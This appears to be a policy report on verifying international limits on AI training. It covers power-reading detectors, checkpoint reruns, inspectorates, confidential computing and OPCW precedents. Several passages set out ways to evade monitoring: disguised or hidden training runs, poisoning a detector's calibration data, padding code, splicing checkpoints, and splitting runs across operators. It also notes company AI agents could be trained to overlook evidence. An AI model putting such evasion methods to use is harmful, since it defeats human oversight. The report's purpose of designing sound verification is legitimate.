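Suppose a declared operation can use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one as little as 0.5. Ignoring the slack, a cluster that declares 40 per cent of its capacity could hide the use of another 40 per cent. The chips' free time also limits how much the cluster can hide, and the lower limit applies.

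Kimpson and colleagues found that inspectors relying only on power readings from Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a shorter number format that runs twice as fast. The 116 per cent is a theoretical worst case, but a work schedule they tested hid at least 41 per cent. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the share fell to 5.9 per cent.

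At full speed, the 10,000 H100s could perform 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. If the A100 results carried over, 41 per cent of that would be as large as the whole declared run, and even 5.9 per cent would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because that is 3 per cent of a 10^26 limit but three times a 10^24 limit, the same audit could be good enough for an agreement with the higher limit and useless for one with the lower. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for months, and they warn that small violations could fall within the margin of error.

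Electrical readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built a detection program using only readings from permitted activity (answering queries or sitting idle), so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had tried to disguise in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

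At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would need software that looks for alarms on many chips at once. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector missed one type of disguised training entirely and raised no extra alarms. The method would suit a data centre that promises to do no training, but Kimpson didn't test whether it could find a second training run hidden behind a declared one, which is the problem in this example.

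Sample reruns answer the question of whether the declared training took place. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Suppose this one saved 1,000, about 86 minutes apart. An inspector picks 20 intervals at random, starts from the earlier copy in each, repeats the training on the same data and compares the result with the later copy. This would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 12 days. If the developer had invented 10 per cent of the intervals, the chance of picking at least one would be:

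1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If it had invented only 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent. A developer could also join genuine pieces of different training runs. Only the joins would then be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest testing every interval with checks that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or testing whether the model has memorised the text it was just trained on.

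If inspectors rerun the declared work and get the same results, that doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. The developer might pad its code with pointless operations that it never ran, so that the declared work seems to have used all the available time. Inspectors therefore have to examine the code as well as the results.

### When three companies hold the evidence

One company could own the chips, another could run the data centre, and a third could rent the computing time to train its model.

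| Company | Evidence it holds | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Purchase contracts, serial numbers, leases, resale and disposal records | What anyone ran on the chips |
| Data-centre or cloud operator | Chip-hours, power use, network layout and traffic, customer accounts | The purpose of a job, or what the customer ran at other sites |
| Developer | Code, training data, saved models, experiment logs, test results | What other customers did in the same building |

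Cloud operators already collect most of the evidence listed in their row of the table for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates these records as highly useful to a national regulator but of little use for verifying a treaty, because each operator records only its own machines. The treaty rating may be too pessimistic when two independent firms record the same transaction. A cloud company wants payment for every hour used, and its customer doesn't want to pay for unused hours, so the bill is harder to falsify than either firm's internal log. This safeguard disappears if the cloud company and the customer are the same firm, as is often the case with Google, or if a government orders both firms to lie.

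Comparing bills would not reveal a training run spread across many operators unless inspectors could combine all the operators' records. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Training BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than a third of the level at which the EU makes data centres report their energy use, although its compute was far above the draft treaty's limit for advance approval.

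### What only the developer can show

Evidence from a data centre can show roughly how much computation took place, but not what the finished model can do, whether the company tested it properly or who may use it. Inspectors have to go to the developer for that information, even if all its chips are in another country.

Inspectors first need proof that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would then check that the weights and code match those in use. The UK AI Security Institute has tried out confidential tests of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. But checking that the weights and code match does not measure the quality of the tests, and Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is still at an early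 stage.

Inspectors would look at customer accounts, staff permissions and logs of internal use to find out who may use the model. These records cover only the copies that the company controls, so a stolen copy could run elsewhere without appearing in them. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside a closely guarded data centre and monitoring everything the model does there.

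*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes furthest in arguing for physical access. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection" proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question employees, but could not change anything. The companies already keep many of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could see which jobs use the most compute and whether a training set teaches a model medical diagnosis or computer hacking, information that a power meter cannot provide.

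The commentary compares hiding a training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is plausible for a large company whose staff use shared systems, but much less so for a small team that a government has set up elsewhere. To find such teams, the proposal relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data. Inspectors would also have to judge whether an experiment makes a model safer or more capable, and many experiments do both. The companies would have to expose nearly all their secrets, which the other technical methods are designed to avoid.

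### Continuous monitoring and its inspectors

Inspectors who visit every few years would miss most training runs, so several proposals rely on continuous monitoring. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, is one such proposal, published in June 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It draws on the centre's database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In that database, two-country treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors are also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as the cameras and seals that nuclear inspectors use.

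They therefore propose a new AI organisation with two main layers. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any measurements companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and follow up anomalies or requests from governments. The proposal also includes automatic triggers for special inspections, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

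The treaty data support an independent inspectorate for an agreement with many members, but less firmly than the proposal implies, because more than half of the arrangements in such treaties have none. Judging by past treaties, an agreement between only the United States and China would use American and Chinese inspectors. The data also can't show that remote monitoring would work for AI. Cameras suit nuclear material because inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone has moved it, whereas AI inspectors need to know what stationary chips are doing. Grid and export data would help them decide which sites to visit, but measuring computation would still require equipment inside the data centre.

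Recruiting the inspectors may be as hard as building the sensors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would keep losing staff to the companies it inspects, and an inspector who hopes for a job at one of them has a reason to be lenient.

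Only some inspectors need to be machine-learning engineers. Technicians can count chips, check seals and read meters, and accountants can compare bills. It is harder to find specialists who can tell whether code contains padding or whether a safety test was any good. Employing forty of them at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than 7 per cent of the $300 million price of the 10,000 chips in the example above. That is modest for the governments involved, but an international body might struggle to justify paying some inspectors several times as much as their colleagues.

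AI systems could do part of the reading. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors that choose their own follow-up questions, and letting the company wipe the auditors' memory afterwards. AI Frontiers suggests letting inspectors use the company's own AI agents to search its files. That would be quick, but the company could have trained those agents to overlook something, so inspectors would need to bring their own agents or repeat a sample of the searches by hand.

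## How can inspectors check a company without taking its secrets?

The most intrusive proposals would let inspectors read an AI developer's code and staff messages, which would reveal much of what a competitor would pay to know. Chemical companies had a similar worry during negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In response, negotiators added a separate annex on confidentiality and rules that let a plant cover items inspectors do not need to see. AI secrets are easier to carry away than chemical ones, so several groups are developing software that examines private data and releases only the result.

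### The Confidentiality Annex

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need for their task. At the thiodiglycol factory described earlier, they need production logs for the mass balance but do not need the customers' ink recipes. If they see a secret unrelated to compliance, they may not record it. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

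Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it marks it as such, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could harm that state or the working of the convention. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts this information into three levels. The last column of the table lists what might belong at each level in an AI agreement.

| Level | Effect of a leak on a state or company | Chemical examples | Possible AI counterpart |
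|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to its interests | General reports on verification, routine letters | Number of declared data centres |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production | Job logs, network layout |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, site plans, customer lists | Weights, training code, training data |

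A state can classify its declarations at any of the three confidentiality levels, but other member governments routinely receive them anyway. The need-to-know rule mainly restricts the OPCW's own staff. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a developer that declared a training run in advance would tell its competitors' governments how large its next model was and when to expect it.

The most sensitive papers usually stay locked up at the plant, and inspectors read them there, so a leak at headquarters can't expose them. The OPCW (2008) asked governments to deliver other confidential documents to its headquarters in person, in a particular room with two of its staff present, and to avoid e-mail, post, couriers and fax.

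Each OPCW job description specifies what confidential information the job holder needs. A government receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee can see confidential information about activities on its territory. All staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The duty of confidentiality has no end date, but the agreement gives lawyers something more to rely on if a former inspector discloses secrets during those five years.

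### What a plant may cover up

The annex lets a government take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The convention's rules on challenge inspections set out how this "managed access" works. They also apply to some routine inspections, when inspectors ask to see parts of the site beyond the declared plant.

Suppose a state suspects that a pesticide factory is secretly making a nerve agent. The factory's most valuable secret is a catalyst that lets it make pesticide cheaply. The host government, advised by the company, might propose the following.

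| What the factory withholds | What it could offer instead |
|---|---|
| The catalyst unit, which staff cover with a sheet | A view of the pipes on either side and a look under part of the sheet |
| A full chemical analysis of a sample | A test that reports only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present |
| Papers in the research office | A look into the room after staff have removed them |
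| Free entry to every building | Entry to a number of buildings that the inspectors choose |

Even if the government declares something secret, such as the catalyst unit, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it shields has nothing to do with the suspected breach.

Each substitute leaves the inspectors less certain. If the site has 100 buildings and the violation occupies three of them, inspectors who choose ten at random have about a 27 per cent chance of entering at least one of the three. If they choose 50, the chance is about 88 per cent, but they also see far more of the company's legitimate business.

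Other treaties allowed similar covers. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, escorts could keep inspectors away from shrouded objects and small containers, but had to declare whether these held any weapons the treaty limited. The 1987 missile treaty allowed the inspected side to lift part of a cover, or to have the object measured or weighed. These methods suit missiles because a sheet hides the details and leaves the size visible, but the size of an AI model's file shows very little about what the model can do.

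### Trial inspections before 1993

Governments tested these procedures before they agreed to the convention. In "national trial inspections", they tried out the draft rules at their own industrial and military sites and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reviews what they learned.

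Britain held four trials at military sites, letting inspectors choose which parts to enter. It concluded that inspectors could check a site effectively without learning its secrets, even if the site stored nuclear weapons. Other trials showed that inspectors with suitable instruments could do the same at ammunition depots. The United States used two trials to test an East German idea, in which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if those leave doubts. Several countries reported that inspectors, officials and staff had to cooperate to settle questions of secrecy quickly.

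This was useful evidence that the procedures could work, but weaker evidence that they could stop a spy, because governments were largely testing themselves and had little reason to send an inspector who would try to steal secrets.

Greco also describes a disagreement about facility agreements. The chemical industry liked them because they adapted the protection to each plant. Sweden proposed doing without them, partly so that the OPCW would not have to store detailed information about every plant. A similar agreement for a data centre might describe its network and security systems, which would make the inspectorate's files a target for spies.

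### A leak from the company's point of view

If an inspector sold a factory's process diagram to a competitor, the factory's owner could not take the case directly to the OPCW and would have to persuade its government to make the allegation. The Director-General must investigate any allegation from a member state, and may consult industry representatives nominated by the states concerned. If the inquiry lasts longer than three months, those involved should receive a progress report.

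The OPCW's Director-General can discipline serving staff, and can censure former staff, bar them from future OPCW jobs or withdraw some of their financial benefits. If a case is serious, he can also waive an inspector's immunity so that a national court can try it.

A government dissatisfied with the result can take it to the Confidentiality Commission. The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision, but the rules contain no such option for a dispute with the OPCW.

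The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, and the OPCW's policy leaves compensation to national governments. Under the 1998 Act, an American company can sue its own government, but a company elsewhere may have no such right. The policy counts harm to a commercial firm as a reason to classify information, but the firm's government decides how to mark its secrets and whether to complain if they leak. In 1991, Greco suggested that governments should have to consider companies' own proposals for protecting confidential information, which the draft didn't mention, but the final annex doesn't require this.

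The best-known breach involved an OPCW inspector's assessment, not a company's secrets. The assessment, of two gas cylinders found after a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared in May 2019 on the website of a group critical of the official findings, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) said she had led the inquiry with two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 witnesses and found that two former officials had committed deliberate and serious breaches. Neither official took part in the inquiry.

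Supporters of the two officials called them whistleblowers. The Daily Herald reported that the Director-General rejected this label and described them as people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Whoever is right about Douma, the secrecy rules that protect a factory also cover an inspector's disagreement with the official finding. An AI inspectorate would need a protected channel for such disagreements. Otherwise, an inspector who thought colleagues had wrongly cleared a developer would have to stay silent or break the rules.

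It is harder to know how often companies' secrets have leaked, because OPCW investigations are confidential and a competitor that copies a process has no reason to announce it. The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and its record is somewhat reassuring. Greco found few alleged cases of staff misconduct up to 1991, none of them very significant. Critics were more concerned that the agency told the public too little.

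### Why AI secrets are harder to protect

Stolen model weights are easier to use than a stolen chemical process diagram. A thief can run the weights on rented chips, while a competitor with the diagram still has to build a plant, learn to run it and buy raw materials. Even a very large model fits on a portable drive, so checking inspectors' bags and wiping their laptops would matter more at an AI developer than at a chemical plant.

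These precautions can't remove a training method from an inspector's memory. An inspector might learn that one kind of practice problem improves a model's programming far more than the others. The inspector could tell a competitor in one sentence, and the competitor could plausibly claim that its own researchers had the same idea. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreements would probably outlast the value of most such methods, because other companies tend to discover them too. But a method is most valuable in its first few months, and an inquiry into a leak could take longer than that. The inquiry into the Douma leaks took about seven months.

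*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general difficulty a "transparency-security trade-off", a term from arms control. The information that would give outsiders confidence is often secret, or so mixed up with secrets that a company can't easily share it without revealing them. One suggested remedy is for an AI system to paraphrase the records and leave out the sensitive details. Inspectors would then need a way to check that the paraphrase had not also left out a violation.

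### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can use it to test a secret model with secret questions. The test runs in an "enclave", a sealed-off part of a computer.

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
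2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The owner of the computer can't read it.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave (an attestation). Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it has approved.
4. The developer sends in its model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted links.
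5. The software runs the test and releases the result that both sides agreed to release. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

The developer can also black out any lines of the code that runs its model that it wants to keep secret. The enclave then checks that those lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. Similarly, inspectors at the factory can see where the pipes from the covered catalyst unit go without seeing the machine itself.

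The arrangement relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to cheat a user. That assumption is reasonable for most commercial tests but much less so for an agreement between the United States and China, because the enclaves in these trials use processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies.

### Proofs and yes-or-no answers

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. It lets one side convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. A common illustration has a colour-blind inspector holding two balls. The owner claims that the balls have different colours but doesn't want to say which is which. The inspector hides them behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. The owner then has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical,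 the owner could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be:

(1/2)^20 ≈ 0.000001

After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what either one is. In principle, a developer could use a much more complicated proof of this kind to show that it trained a model with less than 10^24 FLOP, without handing over the weights or the data.

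Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original work, so proving a large training run is not yet practical. A proof also covers only the computation the developer presents, so it would not reveal a second run elsewhere. When a claim depends on a physical test, checking it can expose the secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose AI system has designed a drug. To check that the molecule works, a possible partner needs a sample to repeat the laboratory test, but could work out the secret structure from that sample.

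Many questions that inspectors care about are not mathematical. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) points out that a proof or an enclave can confirm that a particular program ran, but not that a company's documents and code match its claims. It proposes that an AI model read the private files and give signed answers to an inspector's questions, so that the inspector never sees the files. In one version, however, the company that supplies the AI model sees some of the data.

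To stop an inspector from reconstructing the files by asking endless questions, the system limits leakage to about 80 bits per session, or as much information as 80 yes-or-no answers. The weights of a model that fills two terabytes contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so copying them at that rate would take:

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 80 = 200 billion sessions

The weights would be safe, but a training method might not be. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one option out of 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. That might be enough for a competitor with a list of promising methods to learn which one worked. An agreement would therefore have to limit both the number of questions and their subjects. The factory's sample test does both, since it shows only whether certain listed chemicals are present.

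### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

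Each organisation put its material on its own server along with a fake version in the same format, so a researcher could write the test using only the fakes. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, and checked the enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The real files went to the enclave over encrypted links, and only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result.

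The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a test, but it did not show that the method could protect a valuable model. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, which a developer would normally want to hide. The team also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might reveal secrets.

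A test with real secrets on both sides followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The testers included AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses.

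This was a considerable advance on GPT-2, but Google had more control than an international inspector should accept. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* also reports that removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect or restrict everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The model ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together.

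Better engineering and more money could partly overcome these limits. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. A treaty would also need an enclave that neither the inspected company nor its government controls, which is harder to achieve.

### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

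Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will solve the problem. He begins with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

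Daley builds on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use the same conflict to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to know its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it in a later war. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. AI data centres fit that description, since one cluster can serve a company's customers, its researchers and the armed forces. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

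He thinks the fear of spying can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools make this worse because they can extract more from the same data. Even simple compliance reports might reveal over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from the data its rival stores today.

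Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. Human inspectors notice and remember things they weren't looking for, but both sides can examine an inspection program in advance and make sure it keeps only the agreed result. He also points out that inspectors have secrets too. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass.

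His reply works well for a question that both sides can write as a program, such as whether a model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of questions. In the Gemini test, the two sides answered such a question without handing over their material, which would not have been possible in an ordinary inspection. His reply works less well when the information inspectors must check is itself secret. If an agreement limits the number of chips in a country, inspectors have to count them, and the count reveals much of what Daley expects governments to hide. Cryptography could keep the code and data on those chips private, but inspectors would still have to visit the building.

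Harack thinks the 2024 pilot's approach could already work at scale for commercial models, which seems too confident because the pilot's own team listed larger clusters as a problem for future work. He is more cautious about state secrets, because the makers of confidential computing did not design it to resist a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a data centre that both sides guard and oversee. It would check the developer's original data against fingerprints like those from network taps, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results. This would remove the cloud company's control, but both sides would still have to trust the chips inside.

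Cryptography eases the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, more for companies' secrets than for governments'. It can't settle Daley's political point, because no proof can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. A critic can always describe some way of cheating that the system might miss. Daley proposes that rival experts jointly test what each method detects and what it reveals before governments take fixed positions. The tests would include cases where inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, though none involved a hostile state.

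His model is a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, though he accepts that two decades is too long for AI. The chemical trial inspections are a faster precedent. Governments could start with trial inspections of their own data centres, as Britain did with its military sites, and then invite a rival's experts to try to uncover secrets.

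## What happens when a declaration is wrong or access is refused?

Inspectors may find that a company's figures don't add up, or that they can't get into a building, even when they protect the company's secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out escalating responses to such problems, from a request to correct a form to referral to the UN Security Council. OPCW staff and the inspected government settle minor problems between them. More serious steps depend on other governments, which are often reluctant to take them.

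### From a corrected form to the Security Council

| Response | Who starts it | Who decides, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Request for further information in a declaration | OPCW inspectors | The government amends its declaration; no vote |
| "Issue requiring further attention" | OPCW inspectors | OPCW staff follow it up with the government; no vote |
| "Uncertainty" | OPCW inspectors | The Director-General asks for an explanation and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council |
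| Clarification (Article IX) | Any state party | The questioned state must answer within 10 days |
| Special session of all members | A state whose doubts remain after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent | A third of the members must support the request |
| Challenge inspection (Article IX) | Any state party | It goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote against it within 12 hours |
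| Demand that a state put matters right | Executive Council | 28 of 41 votes; the Council sets the deadline |
| Suspension of rights, or a call for collective measures (Article XII) | The Conference, the annual meeting of all members | Two-thirds of those voting, if there is no consensus |
| Referral to the United Nations | The Council or the Conference | The same majorities |

A state that suspects another of a breach can write to it directly or go through the Executive Council. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, the Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the suspected state has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the answer within another 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can request more information, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence. The convention sets no deadline for the experts' report.

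A state can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection immediately. Most Council decisions need 28 votes in favour, but stopping the inspection takes 31. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both have seats on the Council, the inspection goes ahead when any nine of the other 39 members abstain.

The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, although it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the team lands. A violator could therefore have five days to clean up. The inspection itself may last 84 hours. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

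The penalties are modest. The Conference can suspend a state's rights under the convention and recommend collective measures such as sanctions, but members are free to ignore the recommendation. It cannot fine a state or expel it. Two governments that disagree about what the convention means can go to the International Court of Justice only if both consent. None of these procedures applies to a company.

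### Declaration errors in an ordinary year

In 2024, OPCW inspectors recorded no uncertainties in their 200 industry inspections, though they raised 11 issues requiring further attention and asked for further information in 108 cases. Chemical companies may be complying well, or inspectors may be avoiding the term "uncertainty" because using it may bring a government before the Council. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

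Mistakes in declarations sent inspectors to plants that were not open to inspection in three of the 137 OCPF inspections. Together, these three inspections probably used about 25 inspector-days, little more than 1 per cent of the year's total. The opposite error, leaving out a plant that should be on the list, is more worrying because routine inspections will not reveal it, so the OPCW has no comparable count.

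Governments also often submit their declarations late. Of the 102 states that declared their past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline. A delay of a few months could matter more for AI than for chemical plants, because a training run may be over by then.

The least reassuring figures are the mismatches between declared exports and declared imports. For 2023, governments declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them (70 per cent), involving 89 countries, showed discrepancies.

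The OPCW's annual report doesn't break the discrepancies down by cause, but honest companies and officials can produce them in several ways:

- A German firm ships 40 tonnes in December and the cargo reaches Brazil in January. Germany reports it for one year and Brazil for the next, so a single shipment creates a mismatch in both years.
- One country counts the full weight of a 100-tonne mixture, while the other counts only the 35 tonnes of listed chemical in it.
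- The goods pass through a port in a third country, and the importer names that country as the origin.
- A small importer doesn't know that it has to report, or a customs code covers several chemicals at once.

With so many honest mistakes, a discrepancy is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose every illegal diversion caused a mismatch, and 70 per cent of honest transfers did too. Finding a mismatch would then multiply the odds of a diversion by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Reports match much more often for the more dangerous Schedule 1 chemicals, which are transferred in small quantities that both sides must notify in advance. Both governments reported 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. If that rate is typical, by the same reasoning a missing report would multiply the odds by 29.

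Self-reporting can therefore work when there are few transactions and both sides describe each one before it happens. An AI agreement could require the same for chips, which have serial numbers. Shipping dates and mixtures would cause no confusion if the seller and the buyer each had to file the same list of serial numbers. Reports of rented computing time would be harder to match, because a cloud company and its customer may count the hours differently unless the agreement specifies how to count them.

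### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years the convention has been in force. The OPCW received no request in 2024. Its Council discussed two serious disputes in March 2026, and the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) mentions only requests for clarification in both cases.

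The first dispute concerned the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. Mauritania, Chad and Benin had asked for clarification by July 2025, and Sudan had replied, but the matter was still before the Council eight months later. The second concerned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom had concluded that he was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. They asked Russia for clarification on 5 March, and the request went to Moscow the same day.

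A lack of need can't fully explain the lack of challenge inspections, because governments have repeatedly said that they suspect others. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention in the treaty's first years. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports that the United States still believes Iran has an illicit programme, as do Israel and several Western allies. Iran has denied the accusation, and the United States has never asked for an inspection to test it.

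Fear of finding nothing is a better explanation for the Iranian case. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The accused then has days to remove the evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can say the OPCW has cleared it. It may also demand an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites in return.

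Other governments have had easier ways to get inspectors in. Ukraine has invited the OPCW for three technical assistance visits since Russia's invasion, and samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas banned as a method of warfare. In Syria, the OPCW's Council ordered inspections of two research sites twice a year, with access to every room. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes a possible challenge inspection after the attack on Douma as "uncharted territory", although inspectors had worked in Syria for years.

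No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, and that probably now discourages states from doing so, since the first request would be an extraordinary step. Poor preparation is a less convincing reason. Conferences reviewing the convention have long asked the OPCW to be ready for a challenge inspection, the OPCW (2025) still reports to its members on this duty, and its inspectors train for one.

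For AI, this suggests that a right to demand inspections may deter less than it appears to. A government that suspected a rival's data centre would have the same worries about its intelligence sources and about finding nothing. It would also know that an operator can stop a training run and overwrite a chip's memory much faster than it could dismantle a factory production line.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

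Syria joined the convention in 2013, under American and Russian pressure and the threat of air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified that all of them were destroyed, along with the chemicals Syria had declared. But from 2014 OPCW staff found gaps in the declaration, and by the end of 2024 they had raised 26 issues, of which 19 were unresolved. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, and the additions included six chemical warfare agents.

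Access to a site did not always settle the question. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. Six years and eight rounds of inspections later, Syria had still not given the OPCW enough technical information to close the issue.

The higher steps were slow too. In July 2020, after OPCW investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and resolve every open issue. The demand passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did none of what the Council asked. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The suspension did not make the government cooperate.

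Syria cooperated only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, interview the old programme's experts and copy tens of thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 inspectors had found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs, rockets and other munitions. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to its weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved, and the 19 issues were still open.

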